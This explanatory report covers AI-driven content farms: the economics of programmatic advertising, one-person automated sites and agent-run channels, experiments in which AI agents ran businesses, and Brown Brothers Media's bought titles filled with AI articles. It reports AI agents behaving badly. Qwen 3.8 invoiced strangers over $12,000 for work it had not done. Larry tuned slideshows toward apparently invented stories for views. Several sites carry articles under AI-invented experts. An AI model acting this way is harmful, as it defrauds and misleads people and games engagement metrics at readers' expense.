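# AI content farms that run themselves for advertising money

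## How automated publishing earns advertising money

A content farm publishes large amounts of cheap material, mainly to attract visits that earn advertising money. The material may be news articles, recipes, podcasts, videos or radio programmes. The farm's operator is the person or company that sets it up and receives its income. Since ChatGPT made language models (programs that write text on request) widely available in late 2022, many farms have replaced their writers with software, and a few operators have tried to automate the rest of the work too. Critics call much of the output "AI slop", meaning low-quality AI-generated material published in bulk.

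Content farms existed before AI could write their articles. Around 2010, companies such as Demand Media and Associated Content paid freelancers to write thousands of articles a month on topics people were searching for online, sometimes for $3.50 apiece. Demand Media owned the how-to site eHow, and Yahoo bought Associated Content for $90 million. Google lowered such pages in its search rankings in 2011, and Yahoo closed its farm in 2014.

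By early 2024, AI content farms were common enough to appear in surveys of misuse. Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Misuse*, took 191 cases that the media had reported between January 2023 and March 2024 and sorted them by goal. Making money was the second most common goal, at 21% of cases, behind swaying public opinion (27%) and ahead of fraud (18%). The content farmers were mostly private individuals and occasionally small companies, and they needed little technical skill.

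The 21% covers more than content farming. It also includes the sale of fake sexual images of celebrities, for instance, and it comes from a table that counts tactics, several of which can belong to one case. Of the 51 entries under profit, 14 concerned producing or spreading material in bulk. But the true share could be much higher because, as Marchal and colleagues acknowledge, the press pays less attention to cases that do less visible harm, and the harm from a website full of machine-written recipes is hard to see.

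### From a page view to a payment

Most websites do not find their own advertisers. They rely on programmatic advertising, the automatic auction that sells each advertising slot on a page as the page loads. Häglund and Björklund (2022), in *AI-Driven Contextual Advertising*, put the length of the whole transaction at about 300 milliseconds, roughly the blink of an eye, and the number of auctions at tens of billions a day. One auction runs like this:

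1. A reader opens a page that has an empty slot. The chance to show one advert to one reader is an impression.
2. The site's ad server, the program that fills its slots, passes the opportunity to a supply-side platform, a company that sells impressions on behalf of publishers.
3. The supply-side platform puts the impression up for sale on an ad exchange. Information about the reader goes with it, often drawn from cookies and browser data, and sometimes information about the subject of the page.
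4. Demand-side platforms, which buy on behalf of advertisers, estimate what this impression is worth to each campaign and send in bids.
5. The exchange picks the winner, and the winning advert appears in the slot before the reader has started on the first line.

Bidders rely mainly on what they know about the reader, which is a large part of why content farms can exist. A car maker that wants to reach someone who looked at cars yesterday can reach that person on a newspaper's site or on a farm's, and the farm's impression may well be cheaper. Advertisers can exclude sites they dislike, but there are far too many for a marketing department to check. In an American industry sample from early 2026, the advertisers who bought least carefully had adverts running on 67,049 websites and apps.

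Many small sites sell their ad slots through Google's AdSense service. According to Google's *AdSense revenue share*, the publisher receives 80% of what remains after the buying platform has taken its fee. When the buying platform is Google Ads, that fee averages 15% of the advertiser's spending, as Google's *Evolving how publishers monetize with AdSense* explains. So out of each advertising dollar, Google Ads keeps about 15 cents on average, and the publisher gets 80% of the remaining 85 cents, or 68 cents. The fee varies because many advertisers pay per click or per sale while the publisher earns per impression, and Google absorbs the difference in each case.

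The best public accounts of the wider market come from the Association of National Advertisers (ANA), an American trade body. Its *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* for the first quarter of 2026 traced $160 million of spending through the auction, impression by impression. It divided the participating advertisers into two halves by how much of their money bought adverts of decent quality.

| Where each advertising dollar went, January to March 2026 | Better-performing half | Weaker half |
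|---|---|---|
| Buying platform's fee | 6.6% | 8.2% |
| Data | 3.4% | 5.0% |
| Other buying costs | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Selling platform's fee | 12.8% | 11.8% |
| Seller of the slot | 72.9% | 70.5% |

The seller's share is close to the AdSense figure, which suggests that a site owner can expect about 70 cents of each dollar by either route. The table leaves out the fees that advertisers also pay to agencies and ad-serving companies. The intermediaries' total across the market was 27.2% by the second quarter, according to ANA (2026).

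In the weaker half, 16.0% of all spending went on adverts that loaded where the reader could not properly see them, and a further 21.4% went on adverts whose visibility nobody could measure. Sellers received the money in both cases. An earlier ANA study, from 2023, found that only 36 cents of each dollar effectively reached a consumer. On the measure that the trade body now uses, the figure for the second quarter of 2026 was 45 cents. Because the auction pays out before anyone has checked whether an advert did any good, publishers with little to offer can still earn money from it.

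Google owns a buying tool, an exchange (AdX) and the ad server that many publishers use (DFP). In April 2025 an American court found that it had built illegal monopolies in ad technology. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Judge Leonie Brinkema declined to order a sale of the exchange or the server and instead imposed six years of conduct rules. Google's server must now work with rival exchanges on the same terms as with AdX, and publishers no longer need to go through AdX to reach advertisers who use Google's main buying tool. Montoya considers this a modest result. If the rules bring more bidders to each ad slot and raise prices, content farms stand to gain along with the newspapers that testified against Google, because both sell through the same auctions.

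The operator of an account on Facebook, YouTube or TikTok owns no advertising slots to auction. Instead, the platform sells the adverts and pays account holders according to the views or engagement their posts get, a scheme known as a revenue share. The platform also decides who may join the scheme and can remove an account from it without deleting the account. AdSense applies the same percentage to all publishers wherever they live, though Google does not disclose the share for every product. A partner company that manages a site's adverts takes a further cut.

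### The break-even point

Publishers track their income by RPM (revenue per mille), the amount they earn per thousand views. Google's *Revenue per thousand impressions (RPM)* gives the formula as estimated earnings divided by the number of page views, times 1,000. A site that earned 15 cents from 25 page views has an RPM of $6. RPM can also be calculated per thousand advert impressions, and the two figures are easy to confuse. If a site carries three adverts on each page and earns $180 from 15,000 page views, its page RPM is $12, but its advert RPM is only $4 because those views produced 45,000 advert impressions. Below, RPM always refers to pages.

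The profit of a content farm is then

profit = views × RPM ÷ 1,000 − costs.

A hypothetical farm publishes 1,000 articles a month, generates each for 5 cents, and pays $30 for hosting, so its monthly costs are $80. At an RPM (revenue per 1,000 views) of $5, it needs 16,000 views a month to break even, or 16 per article. If human writers produced the same articles at $50 each, monthly costs would rise to $50,030, and the farm would need just over 10 million views, or about 10,000 per article.

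An RPM (revenue per thousand page views) of $5 is plausible. If advertisers pay $4 per thousand impressions, the publisher receives $2.72 after Google's share, so a page with two adverts has an RPM of $5.44. The average open-auction price in ANA's sample was $3.58 per thousand impressions, but that includes adverts on streaming television, which a website cannot sell.

The farm needs an average of only 16 views per article to break even, so a single article with 16,000 views pays for itself and for 999 others that nobody opens. The operator therefore has no financial reason to work out beforehand which articles deserve writing. It is cheaper to publish all of them and see which ones attract readers. Once the hosting is paid for, one more article at 5 cents needs only ten views to earn back its cost. Even if the RPM fell to $1, the whole farm would break even at 80 views per article. A publisher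 who spends $50 on each article has to choose which ones to produce, and making that choice is a large part of an editor's job.

These figures also show why farms grow so large. With an average of 100 views per article, the hypothetical farm takes in $500 a month and keeps $420, which is hardly enough to live on. With 10,000 articles and the same average, it would take in $5,000 and keep $4,470. It is doubtful that the average would hold, because software can produce ten times as many articles in an afternoon without attracting ten times as many readers. At 5 cents an article, finding readers is harder than producing more articles.

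Some operators buy their traffic. A made-for-advertising site exists to show as many adverts as possible, usually to visitors who have been paid for or tricked into coming. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an operator pays 2 cents for each visitor who clicks on an advert for a slideshow of celebrity houses. If the visitor clicks through ten pages at an RPM of $5, the visit brings in 5 cents and the operator makes a profit of 3 cents. The content of the articles hardly matters as long as it keeps the visitor clicking. Many content farms buy no traffic and rely on free visits from search engines and social media, so content farms and made-for-advertising sites overlap but are not the same.

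Large advertisers had nearly stopped paying for made-for-advertising sites by late 2025, when ANA (2025) reported a record low of 0.39% of spending. The share rose to 1.1% in the first quarter of 2026, and ANA named AI slop as a growing part of the problem. Requests for adverts from AI-written sites have also been climbing. The rise in spending is weak evidence of a trend, however, because the number of advertisers supplying data nearly doubled between the two quarters, from 35 to 66, and the new ones may account for some of the change. In the same document, ANA also calls fraud and made-for-advertising sites "increasingly non-issues". The figures come from companies that pay to have their spending audited, and a farm's income probably comes disproportionately from advertisers that don't.

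### How much of the work software can do

A content farm repeats the same steps in every medium. It usually chooses a topic based on evidence of demand, such as a rising search term, a rival's popular story or a post that did well last week. A language model then writes the article or script, often from another outlet's text, following a reusable prompt that sets the length, tone and headline style. An image generator supplies the picture, and in audio or video a synthetic voice replaces the presenter. Publishing is easy because the systems that run most websites accept posts directly from other programs.

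The pages then reach readers through search results, social media, bought adverts or Google Discover, the personalized feed of articles that Google shows on phones without a search. The advertising account collects the income from these visits and shows which pages earned it. The operator uses those reports to make more of what earned money and drop what did not, and the cycle repeats.

Software can take over any of these steps, and "AI-generated" describes very different arrangements depending on which steps are automated. Four of these arrangements are worth distinguishing.

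| Arrangement | Who decides what to make | Who makes it | Who runs the business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human writers using AI | People | People, with AI drafts or edits | People |
| Scripted pipeline | A person, through rules set in advance | Software | People |
| AI agent that decides what to make | The agent | The agent | People |
| AI agent that also runs the business | The agent | The agent | The agent, within limits that a person sets |

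A scripted pipeline is software that generates and publishes content in a fixed sequence of steps set by a person. It might fetch the day's trending searches every hour, send each one to a language model with the same instruction, and post whatever the model returns. An AI agent is a language model that chooses its own next steps and acts through tools such as a browser, an email account or a publishing system. An agent told to run a gardening site might check the traffic figures, find that articles about tomatoes get more visits than articles about roses, write another about tomatoes, and then email a seed company about sponsorship.

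A farm's place in the table is better judged by what happens when something breaks than by how much it publishes. A pipeline can publish thousands of articles a day unattended without making any decisions of its own, while an agent might produce one podcast a week. If the source of trending searches goes dead, a pipeline halts or publishes nonsense until a person repairs it. An agent can notice the fault and look for another source, or drop the plan and do something else, which the operator may or may not have wanted.

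Even in the last row, a person still has to do some jobs. Advertising income has to go into a bank account, and banks open accounts for people and companies. Advertising networks and platforms check the identity of whoever they pay and ask for tax details. An agent may find a sponsor and negotiate the price by email, but the deal binds the operator, because a contract needs a party that a court can hold to it. The operator can pass the checks once, give the agent a payment card and passwords, and do very little after the first few hours. This setup does leave a name on file, which matters to anyone who later wants to hold somebody responsible.

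### What views measure

In the adjusting step, a farm, or an agent in charge of one, uses views and earnings to work out what to make. A view records that somebody's browser loaded a page. It doesn't show whether the reader found the answer, believed something false or left annoyed after four seconds. Views are a proxy metric, a number that stands in for something harder to measure, in this case usefulness to readers.

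Views are a rough guide to usefulness when publishers are trying to be useful, because people tend to return to sites that help them and recommend them to friends. They become a worse guide when a publisher tries to increase views directly. For example, two articles might cover the deadline for filing a tax return. The first gives the date in its opening line, and the reader leaves after one page view, which earns the publisher half a cent at an RPM of $5. The second has a headline about a shock change to the rules and spreads the answer over four pages, earning 2 cents from the same reader. A publisher who judges the articles by income will conclude that the second is four times as good and order more like it.

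Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops tracking what it was meant to track once it becomes a target. The economist Charles Goodhart made the point about British monetary policy in the 1970s. This can happen without any dishonesty. An operator who would be happy to publish useful articles, but who keeps whatever earns most and discards the rest, will still drift towards the four-page version, and the gap between earnings and usefulness tends to widen as the selection gets stricter.

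The freelance farms of 2010 had the same incentive, but automation makes it cheaper to act on. A pipeline can test hundreds of topics a day because each failure costs 5 cents, while an editor who pays by the article can afford to test only a few headlines. An AI agent with access to the earnings reports can also change its approach from one article to the next without waiting for an editorial meeting.

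Advertisers want sales or a better reputation, but their bidding software relies on clicks as a proxy because it can record them immediately. Häglund and Björklund note that this quick feedback is one reason machine learning suits programmatic auctions so well, and that it is much harder to train models on a brand's reputation, since one advert may have almost no measurable effect on it. They cite work in which filtering out accidental clicks made the trained models markedly better. A page crowded with adverts will collect many accidental clicks, and a bidding system that doesn't filter them out can rate the page as an excellent place to advertise.

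Advertisers have responded by adopting a stricter measure. The ANA now counts an impression as good only if it is measurable, viewable, free of fraud and not on a made-for-advertising site. This rules out some of the crudest tricks and gives advertisers a better idea of what they paid for. But all four conditions concern the advert and the kind of site it appears on, so an impression on an article full of errors can still meet them all.

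## One-person sites and channels left to run themselves

An article that costs 5 cents needs only a handful of views to break even. Since 2024, several people have tried running content farms on their own and published their figures. Nearly all found that software could fill a site or channel with little trouble, but that hardly anyone viewed the results.

### A news site for $365.63

In June 2024 a reporter at 404 Media, a technology news site with a staff of four, tried to replace the staff with software. A search for "automated news" on Fiverr, a marketplace for freelance work, brought up 471 people offering to build automated news sites. The reporter hired Mohamed Sawah, a freelancer in Turkey to whom NewsGuard, a company that tracks online misinformation, had already traced four AI-written news sites. The new site, Prototype.Press, was running two days later.

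| What the money bought | Cost |
|---|---|
| Sawah's fee, including AI rewriting | $250.00 |
| Domain name and a year's hosting | $59.88 |
| Plugin that copies articles from other sites | $42.00 |
| Tax and service fees | $13.75 |
| Total | $365.63 |

The reporter already had an account with OpenAI, so its charges for using ChatGPT came on top.

Prototype.Press was a scripted pipeline built mainly around a plugin for the publishing system WordPress that follows other sites' feeds of new articles. When 404 Media, Wired, CNET, The Verge or the innovation section of Forbes published something, the plugin passed it to ChatGPT, apparently with an instruction to summarize it. The result went online under a new headline, with a picture taken from the original.

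Very little of this was new. A company called ValvePress had been selling the plugin since March 2011, and customers had bought it almost 40,000 times. Before ChatGPT, they could connect it to a "spinner", a program that swaps words for synonyms to disguise copied text, a job that a language model does in much better English.

On 17 June the site published 53 articles, while the four journalists at 404 Media publish between two and six on a good day. The reporter had spent less than an hour on the project and found no factual errors in the copy. But several articles referred to "the author", meaning the 404 Media reporter whose work ChatGPT was rewriting, without naming that person or linking to the original. A report about people using a video generator to make pornography ended with a paragraph on responsible use that was not in 404 Media's original.

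Prototype.Press could only repeat what other outlets had already reported, and it had almost no traffic. When the staff noticed that it was also rewriting an in-depth investigation from Wired, the reporter hid the site from the public. It had been up for about a week, which is too short to show whether such a site can find readers. It needed few to break even, since at an RPM (revenue per thousand page views) of $5, about 73,000 views would have earned back the $365.63 spent on it. Over a year at 53 articles a day, that is fewer than four views per article.

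AJ Kohn, a search consultant the reporter interviewed, thought that many of these sites find readers for a while, and that Google usually catches them, though some get a lot of traffic first. He estimated earnings of $10,000, from 500,000 visits at $20 per thousand. At $5 per thousand, the same visits would bring in $2,500, still almost seven times what Prototype.Press cost. Kohn based the $20 on sites he runs on the side, and no farm's accounts were available to check it. When asked what clients earn, Sawah said only that it "varies a lot".

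The Wall Street Journal's *How I Built an AI-Powered, Self-Running Propaganda Machine for $105* (2024), published two months earlier, describes a similar site. A Fiverr developer built it for Jack Brewster of NewsGuard, and it rewrote Ohio news to favour whichever Senate candidate Brewster named in the prompt. Brewster put the running costs at about $8 a month for 50 to 100 articles a day. He kept the site behind a password, so it could not attract readers or advertisers.

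### Larry, an agent with a TikTok account

A scripted pipeline cannot respond to a lack of readers. Prototype.Press, for example, kept producing articles after the reporter had hidden the site. An AI agent that can see its own view counts can at least try a different approach when they are low.

In November 2025, the developer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw, a free program that connects a language model to other software and lets it carry out tasks there. It gave hobbyists an easy way to set up such agents. According to *Agents Unleashed*, it took off in late January 2026 after a post on a popular technology forum. The uses listed in Scientific American's *OpenClaw* are mostly office chores, such as sending emails, managing calendars and checking in for flights. Within weeks, people were also using it to publish.

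The most widely retold case is "Larry", an OpenClaw agent that Oliver Henry installed on an old gaming PC to promote two iPhone apps. One app shows a room redecorated in different styles, and the other previews the effect of lip filler. Larry ran on Anthropic's model Claude and used an OpenAI image generator to make TikTok slideshows, typically six pictures of one room in different styles. *How an AI Agent Got Millions of TikTok Views in One Week* (David, 2026) reports 500,000 views in five days, with 234,000 for the best slideshow. Nevo David founded Postiz, the posting service that Larry uses.

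Larry's first slideshows did badly. Three with captions about the app or interior design drew 905, 879 and 2,671 views. The one that reached 234,000 told a story in which a tenant shows AI pictures of the flat to a landlord who has forbidden any changes. A version with a mother got 167,000 views, and another with a landlord got 147,000. Larry logged the view counts and rewrote its own instructions about 20 times in the first week, until it had a formula in which somebody objects, sees the AI pictures and changes their mind. Nothing in David's account suggests that the landlord existed, and the view counts did not measure whether a story was true.

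Henry still did part of the work. For each post he opened TikTok, added music and pressed publish, which took about a minute. He also went through 10 to 15 caption ideas at a time with Larry and helped to choose the best. David stresses that Henry wrote none of them, but choosing them was probably the most valuable job in the operation, because the slideshows differed mainly in their captions, and this made a difference of more than 200,000 views. Henry was also already good at it. According to gu-log (2026), he had made TikTok posts by hand for years, and some had reached a million views, several times Larry's best.

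David's reported totals are inconsistent. In the title, David claims millions of views in a week, but the text gives just over 500,000. The three best slideshows had 548,000 views combined, and David mentions a fourth with more than 100,000, so the total must have been at least 648,000 unless the counts were taken on different days.

None of the reported income came from advertising. Henry's two apps had 108 paying subscribers, who brought in $588 a month. That is one subscriber for every 4,600 views, if all the subscribers came from the slideshows. The pictures for each post cost 50 cents, and David gives no figure for the cost of running Claude. Luminary Lane's *Oliver Henry's Larry on OpenClaw* (2026) reports 8 million views in a single week and $714 a month. If both accounts are right, sixteen times as many views came with only a fifth more income. The comparison is uncertain because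 the retellings disagree on which views belong with which income. In any case, Larry was closer to an advertising department than to a content farm, because the money came from selling Henry's apps and not from the views themselves.

### Channels that nobody checked

In the same weeks, a developer who writes as feralghost gave another OpenClaw agent a much vaguer order, to build an audience online. *I Ran an AI Agent 24/7 for 55 Days* (feralghost, 2026) reports that the agent chose what to make and put out 104 YouTube videos in 55 days without any human editing. The videos drew 8,600 views in total, about 83 each, and four subscribers.

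The agent cost $115 a month to run, or roughly $210 over the 55 days, which is about $24 per thousand views. Even if those views had earned $5 per thousand, feralghost would have spent nearly five dollars for each dollar earned. Software had cut the cost of each video to about $2, but the videos averaged 83 views, far too few to recover that.

Larry ran on the same framework, so the framework can't explain the gap between them. The gap may be due to Henry's judgment about captions, or to Larry having one narrow subject and a product to show. It may also be luck, since a few posts can bring in most of an account's views, and two cases are too few to tell.

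*How to Build a Faceless YouTube Channel* (Karo and Rusnok, December 2026) reports a rough comparison between two YouTube channels run by Daniel Rusnok, a software engineer, one unattended and one by hand. On the unattended channel, Left No Trace, AI picked the topics, wrote the scripts, made the videos and published them without anyone watching them first. After three and a half weeks it had 42 Shorts (YouTube's brief vertical videos), 1,609 views, five subscribers and no income. The other channel, Bohemia Chronicles, tells stories from Czech history. Rusnok approved a storyboard for every video and reworked most of them before publication, but this channel also earned nothing.

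The most popular Bohemia Chronicles video, about a man burned despite a promise of safe conduct, had 745 views, nearly half the combined total for the 42 unattended Shorts on Left No Trace. But Bohemia Chronicles had been running since July and covered different subjects. Rusnok was also hardly a neutral judge, since he had built Left No Trace to break his own rule that a person should decide what a video has to say. By his description, its videos changed topic but barely changed in structure, and YouTube can refuse advertising income to channels that mass-produce repetitive videos. Human supervision may well have helped Bohemia Chronicles, but it did not make the channel profitable.

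*I created a 100% automated youtube shorts channel* describes an earlier experiment that used scripts and free AI tools to post a YouTube Short every day. The builder reports 52 subscribers after six months, and says they enjoyed making the channel but hated the videos. Producing more doesn't seem to solve these problems. Live in the Future's *We Accidentally Built a Propaganda Machine* describes a hobbyist's agent that fills seven websites under the names of sixteen invented journalists, on equipment that is running below capacity.

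Some unattended channels do last. Doomscroll.FM, a comedy broadcast from Berlin, has put out new monologues and music every day since 4 July 2025. Software researches the day's news, misreads it for comic effect, writes and voices the script, adds music and publishes the programme. Its makers say no human picks the stories or edits the programme. They label everything as AI-generated and untrue, which most content farms don't do.

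Doomscroll.FM's earnings are not public. The channel has a merchandise shop, and its podcast page names one sponsor, a service for selling old clothes. The studio behind it, Creative Mayhem, also sells the system. Its *Build My Channel* offers customers a similar channel to run on their own machines, or one that the studio runs for a monthly fee. The fee includes human operators for when the system gets stuck. As evidence, the studio cites a year of uninterrupted broadcasting but gives no audience or income figures. Staying on air for a year is a technical achievement, but it doesn't show that anyone is listening.

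### A hundred dollars and sixty days

The builders of these channels let software make the content but ran the business themselves, while the owner of Running Unattended handed the business to an AI agent as well. According to the site's home page, *A business with nobody at the desk*, the agent got $100 on a prepaid card and 60 days to reach a target of $10,000 in revenue. The owner opened the accounts that legally need a person and then stepped back. The agent, which signs its posts as Tally, decides what to sell, what to charge and where to look for customers. It works in scheduled sessions a few times a day, and its only memory between them is a set of text files. The rules forbid spam, fake reviews and pretending to be human.

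Running Unattended publishes a log and articles to attract customers, and carries no adverts. Its first product was a $39 guide to running a business with an AI agent. By the evening of the second day, Tally had come across another AI that sold similar kits. That AI had been running for about 200 days, and its site still listed revenue of $0.

The latest available log, *Week 2 of an AI-run business* (2026), dates from 12 October, the fifteenth day. The site had received 131 visitors in two weeks and sold nothing, and Tally had not spent any of the $100. If each visitor had viewed one page with adverts, an RPM of $5 would have brought in 66 cents.

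By then Tally had compared 27 business ideas and switched from the guide's market to selling shaders, small programs that create visual effects in video games. It built two packs of them in three days, tested them in several versions of the game engine and repaired four effects that didn't work. The work was competent, but a week of posting clips on social media produced only 19 views of the sales page. Two strangers reached the checkout and left without paying.

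Part of the trouble was that the marketplace where Tally wanted to sell the packs blocked its browser at sign-up. The owner had to open the account, but had not replied to a message since day 2. Tally's sessions were also short, typically about four minutes when the norm was an hour, and it usually stopped on the grounds that everything else depended on the owner. In response, it made itself a rule requiring a written excuse for any session shorter than 45 minutes.

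On day 15, Tally forecast between $0 and $500 for the rest of the run and called the $10,000 out of reach. The 60 days were due to end on 26 November, and no final figure has been found.

A longer run did little better. In samiopenlife's *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, an agent with a budget of $30 a day describes earning the $50 from a single contract to build a bot, which it got in the second week. It reports no income after that.

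### Survivorship bias

Larry's numbers stand out among these cases, and part of the reason may be that people who succeed are more likely to tell their stories. Judging a whole group by its visible successes is called survivorship bias. Suppose that 1,000 people each start an unattended channel and 10 of them make money. If all 10 write about it, and only one in 50 of the others does, a reader will find about 30 accounts, a third of them success stories, even though only one in a hundred channels made money.

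People who sell something to imitators have the most reason to publicize a success. Larry's story reached many readers through David, whose company sells the posting service, and the article is also a guide to using it. Luminary Lane, which published the larger figures, is also a vendor. A podcast episode about Larry, Profitable Founder's *How I Make Money with OpenClaw (+Free Skill)*, comes with a free download of Larry's instructions and an invitation to join a community. These interests don't make the figures false. TikTok displays view counts, so a sceptic could check the 234,000, but Henry is the only source for the $588 a month.

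The same pattern extends well beyond Larry. Fortune (2025) profiled Adavia Davis, who has built and sold AI-driven YouTube channels with between 400,000 and just over a million subscribers, and who also offers an online course. The largest income reported for an "autonomous business" is Polsia's $500,000 a month, according to Fleischmann in *Growing a fully-autonomus business to a $500k/mo in 3 months*. Polsia is a platform on which other people set up autonomous businesses, so it can earn a lot from customers who have not yet made a sale. Its founder hopes that, in the long term, the platform will have thousands of companies "each generating real revenue".

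Sellers of ready-made farms have an even more direct interest in looking successful. 404 Media found freelancers on Fiverr promising buyers "100% insured revenue" from advertising. One seller, Sawah, showed the reporter a list of 36 sites, some of which seemed to exist only to promote his services. Instead of real adverts, those sites had still images that looked like adverts for Rolex or Amazon but didn't link to anything.

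People do sometimes write about failures, but those who do are not typical either. A reporter gets an article out of a failed website. Running Unattended offered its weekly record of failure as a free newsletter, on the same page that sold the $39 guide. Rusnok launched a video-making tool, at an introductory price of $169, on the day his account of Left No Trace came out. The tool lets its user approve and edit each scene, so the failure of an unsupervised channel was good publicity for it. Somebody who runs a channel for a month, gets 1,600 views and has nothing to sell will usually stop without writing about it.

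Starting a batch of these ventures and reporting on every one is a better way to find out how often they succeed. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports on seven leading models that were each given $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had no revenue. Computing had cost about $2,800 and purchases $360. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked it. Qwen 3.8 then billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done, and the researchers cancelled the invoices. Muse was idle for over 40 hours in a row.

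Andon Labs, which also has AI agents running radio stations, started 15 businesses on 30 November 2026. Three models ran five each, with $1,000 per business and no human help. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists the sales and losses of each business, including a printer of funeral programmes that made two sales and lost $503. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 had lost money after 77 hours. GPT-6.2 Astra had the best average result, losing $89 per business, though it sold nothing. It spent only $65 per business on advertising, which helped limit its losses.

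None of the 22 ventures made a profit, but the true success rate could still be as high as about 13%, even if each venture counts as an independent trial. That assumption is generous because only ten model entries were involved. Most of the ventures were shops and services, which need paying customers, while a content farm needs only visitors. Both tests also ended within four days. Larry's early slideshows also failed, and a test that stopped after the first three would have recorded fewer than 5,000 views.

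## Brown Brothers Media: bought news titles filled with AI articles

Prototype.Press and most of the unattended channels published plenty but had hardly any readers. Brown Brothers Media, a company registered in Singapore, bought publications that already had readers. The technology news site Futurism investigated the company for months and published its findings in September 2026. Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026), in *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire*, describe how the company buys a title known for one subject, such as space travel or parenting, and fills it with AI-generated articles. They counted many thousands of articles a month across the company's sites.

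### From family blogs to other people's titles

Three Australian brothers, Justin, Lachlan and Brendan Brown, started Brown Brothers Media in about 2020, at first mainly to run their own websites. *Here's Every Known Publication Owned by Brown Brothers Media* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) lists Brendan's Global English Editing, Lachlan's Hack Spirit and Justin's Ideapod among the early ones. Another site presented their mother's teachings, and Justin set up one more with a Brazilian shaman.

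The brothers worked from Vietnam, where living and labour were cheap. AV Club's *Read This* recounts that many of their gig writers came from there or from neighbouring countries such as the Philippines, and were hired to write cheap articles in bulk. The business was much like the freelance content farms of 2010 until language models became good enough to replace the freelancers.

In September 2024, Justin Brown posted a video warning that writers should be "scared right now" about AI. Former insiders told Harrison Dupré and Christian that his own company had dismissed a large proportion of its writers a few months earlier, which he did not mention in the video. Their follow-up article, *You Know Those Three Brothers Who Buy Struggling News Sites* (2026), puts the share higher, at virtually all the writing staff.

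The company bought more sites as it automated more of the writing. This makes financial sense because when an article costs a few cents instead of $50, the buyer of a news site no longer has to pay for a newsroom, and the site itself is the main expense.

| Title | What it was before | When Brown Brothers Media took over |
|---|---|---|
| DMNews | Trade publication for direct marketers | February 2025 |
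| Silicon Canals | Dutch site about European start-ups, founded in 2014 | November 2025 |
| VegOut | Vegan food and lifestyle magazine | Date not announced |
| Space Daily | Space news site more than 30 years old | By April 2026 |

Some sellers expected their publications to continue as before. In Brown Brothers Media's announcement of the Silicon Canals deal, the site's founder, Remco Janssen, praised the buyer's commitment to independent technology journalism. The company said it expected the editorial focus to continue under the existing editor-in-chief. Brown wrote of the purchases in *Expanding Our Network*: "We do not buy sites to strip them for parts." Maggie Ortlieb, who sold VegOut after running it for about ten years, later said that the new owners had "turned it into just another AI-written content website".

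DMNews changed its subject altogether. In announcing the purchase, the company called it a leading platform for self-improvement and lifestyle content, and Justin Brown later expanded the name to "Direct Message News" in a post. This suggests that the company wanted the web address rather than the site's readership of direct marketers.

### What an old address is worth

Search engines rank pages partly by the links that other sites have made to them. Google's founders published the basic method, PageRank, in 1998. It treats each link as a recommendation and gives more weight to links from pages that have many recommendations themselves. On a web of N pages, the score of a page p is usually written as

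PR(p) = 0.15 ÷ N + 0.85 × Σ PR(q) ÷ L(q)

where the sum covers every page q that links to p, and L(q) is the number of links on q. On a toy web of 1,000 pages, a new page that nobody links to scores 0.00015. If a page with a score of 0.01 then includes it among ten links, the new page gains 0.00085 and reaches 0.001, nearly seven times its earlier score.

The formula does not take into account who owns p. People who linked to Space Daily over three decades were recommending its previous owner's work, but their links still add to the site's score now that Brown Brothers Media has bought the address. Links within the site then pass some of that score to new pages, regardless of their content. A new site such as Prototype.Press starts with a low score.

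Google now combines links with many other signals and doesn't publish how much each counts, so outsiders can't tell how much of the company's traffic came with the addresses it bought. AV Club attributes the high rankings to the old sites' reputation and the volume of articles. Reputation is probably only part of the explanation, because the company was already claiming a very large audience in May 2025, six months before it took over Silicon Canals.

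That claim comes from Brown Brothers Media's announcement of the DMNews purchase, which gives the network's reach as more than 50 million page views a month and credits Google Discover and search. Later figures are hard to compare with it because they count readers instead of page views. Justin Brown wrote of more than 40 million readers a month, while Brown Brothers Media's *Company News* claimed over 200 million readers for the whole of 2025, half of them at VegOut. These two figures can both be true if many people returned in several months, but neither Brown nor *Company News* explains how the company counted readers.

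Outside estimates of the network's traffic are at least as high as the company's own figure. Traffic data that Harrison Dupré and Christian reviewed put the network at about 64 million visits a month in 2026. Each visit includes at least one page view, so if both numbers are right, page views have grown by at least 28% since the company claimed 50 million. AV Club says the network had more page views than NPR, the American public radio network, and nearly as many as The Washington Post. Only the company can see its exact traffic, and outside estimates can be very inaccurate.

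At the RPM (revenue per thousand page views) of $5 used earlier, 64 million page views a month would bring in $320,000. The sites could also earn money from sponsorship and affiliate links, which pay a commission when a reader buys something. The company's accounts are not public, but it describes itself as profitable in a job advert.

The purchase price of a title seems small compared with such sums. Silicon Canals sold for a six-figure amount, and Space Daily had an estimated 10 million page views a month after its sale. At the same RPM, that traffic would earn $50,000 a month, enough to recover a price of $100,000 in two months or $1 million in 20, before other costs. This is only a rough indication of scale, because it combines one site's price with another's traffic.

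The previous owner of Space Daily seems to have been moving away from this kind of income. On an undated page, apparently from before the sale, the site announced that it had removed networked advertising from most of its pages and planned to sell ads directly to advertisers in the industry. Direct sales require much more of a publisher than programmatic advertising does, because the site needs an audience that those advertisers value.

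### Engineers who did not exist

In *A Highly Trafficked Space News Site Invented a Fake NASA Engineer*, Tangermann (2026) established that two of Space Daily's new authors, "Dr. Katherine Chen" and "Dr. James Whitfield", did not exist. Chen had supposedly spent fifteen years designing autonomous systems for deep space missions at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and Whitfield supposedly researched aerospace medicine at the European Space Agency. The European agency had no record of ever employing Whitfield. NASA declined to comment, but its website does not mention a Katherine Chen.

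They were among scores of invented reporters, experts and ordinary people with relatable problems that Harrison Dupré and Christian found across the network. Some articles under these names were copied from other outlets' journalism, and others described made-up personal experiences. AV Club mentions impossible inconsistencies in the authors' life stories. Such contradictions are easy to produce because a language model writes each article separately unless somebody gives it a record of what the same "author" has already said.

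An invented expert helps a content farm in the same way as an old web address, by making new text look as if it comes from a source with a history. Google advises publishers to show who wrote an article and what expertise or first-hand experience that person has, and a content farm can fake these details with a made-up biography at almost no cost. Readers are also more likely to believe a warning about a spacecraft if it is attributed to a former NASA engineer than if it is unsigned.

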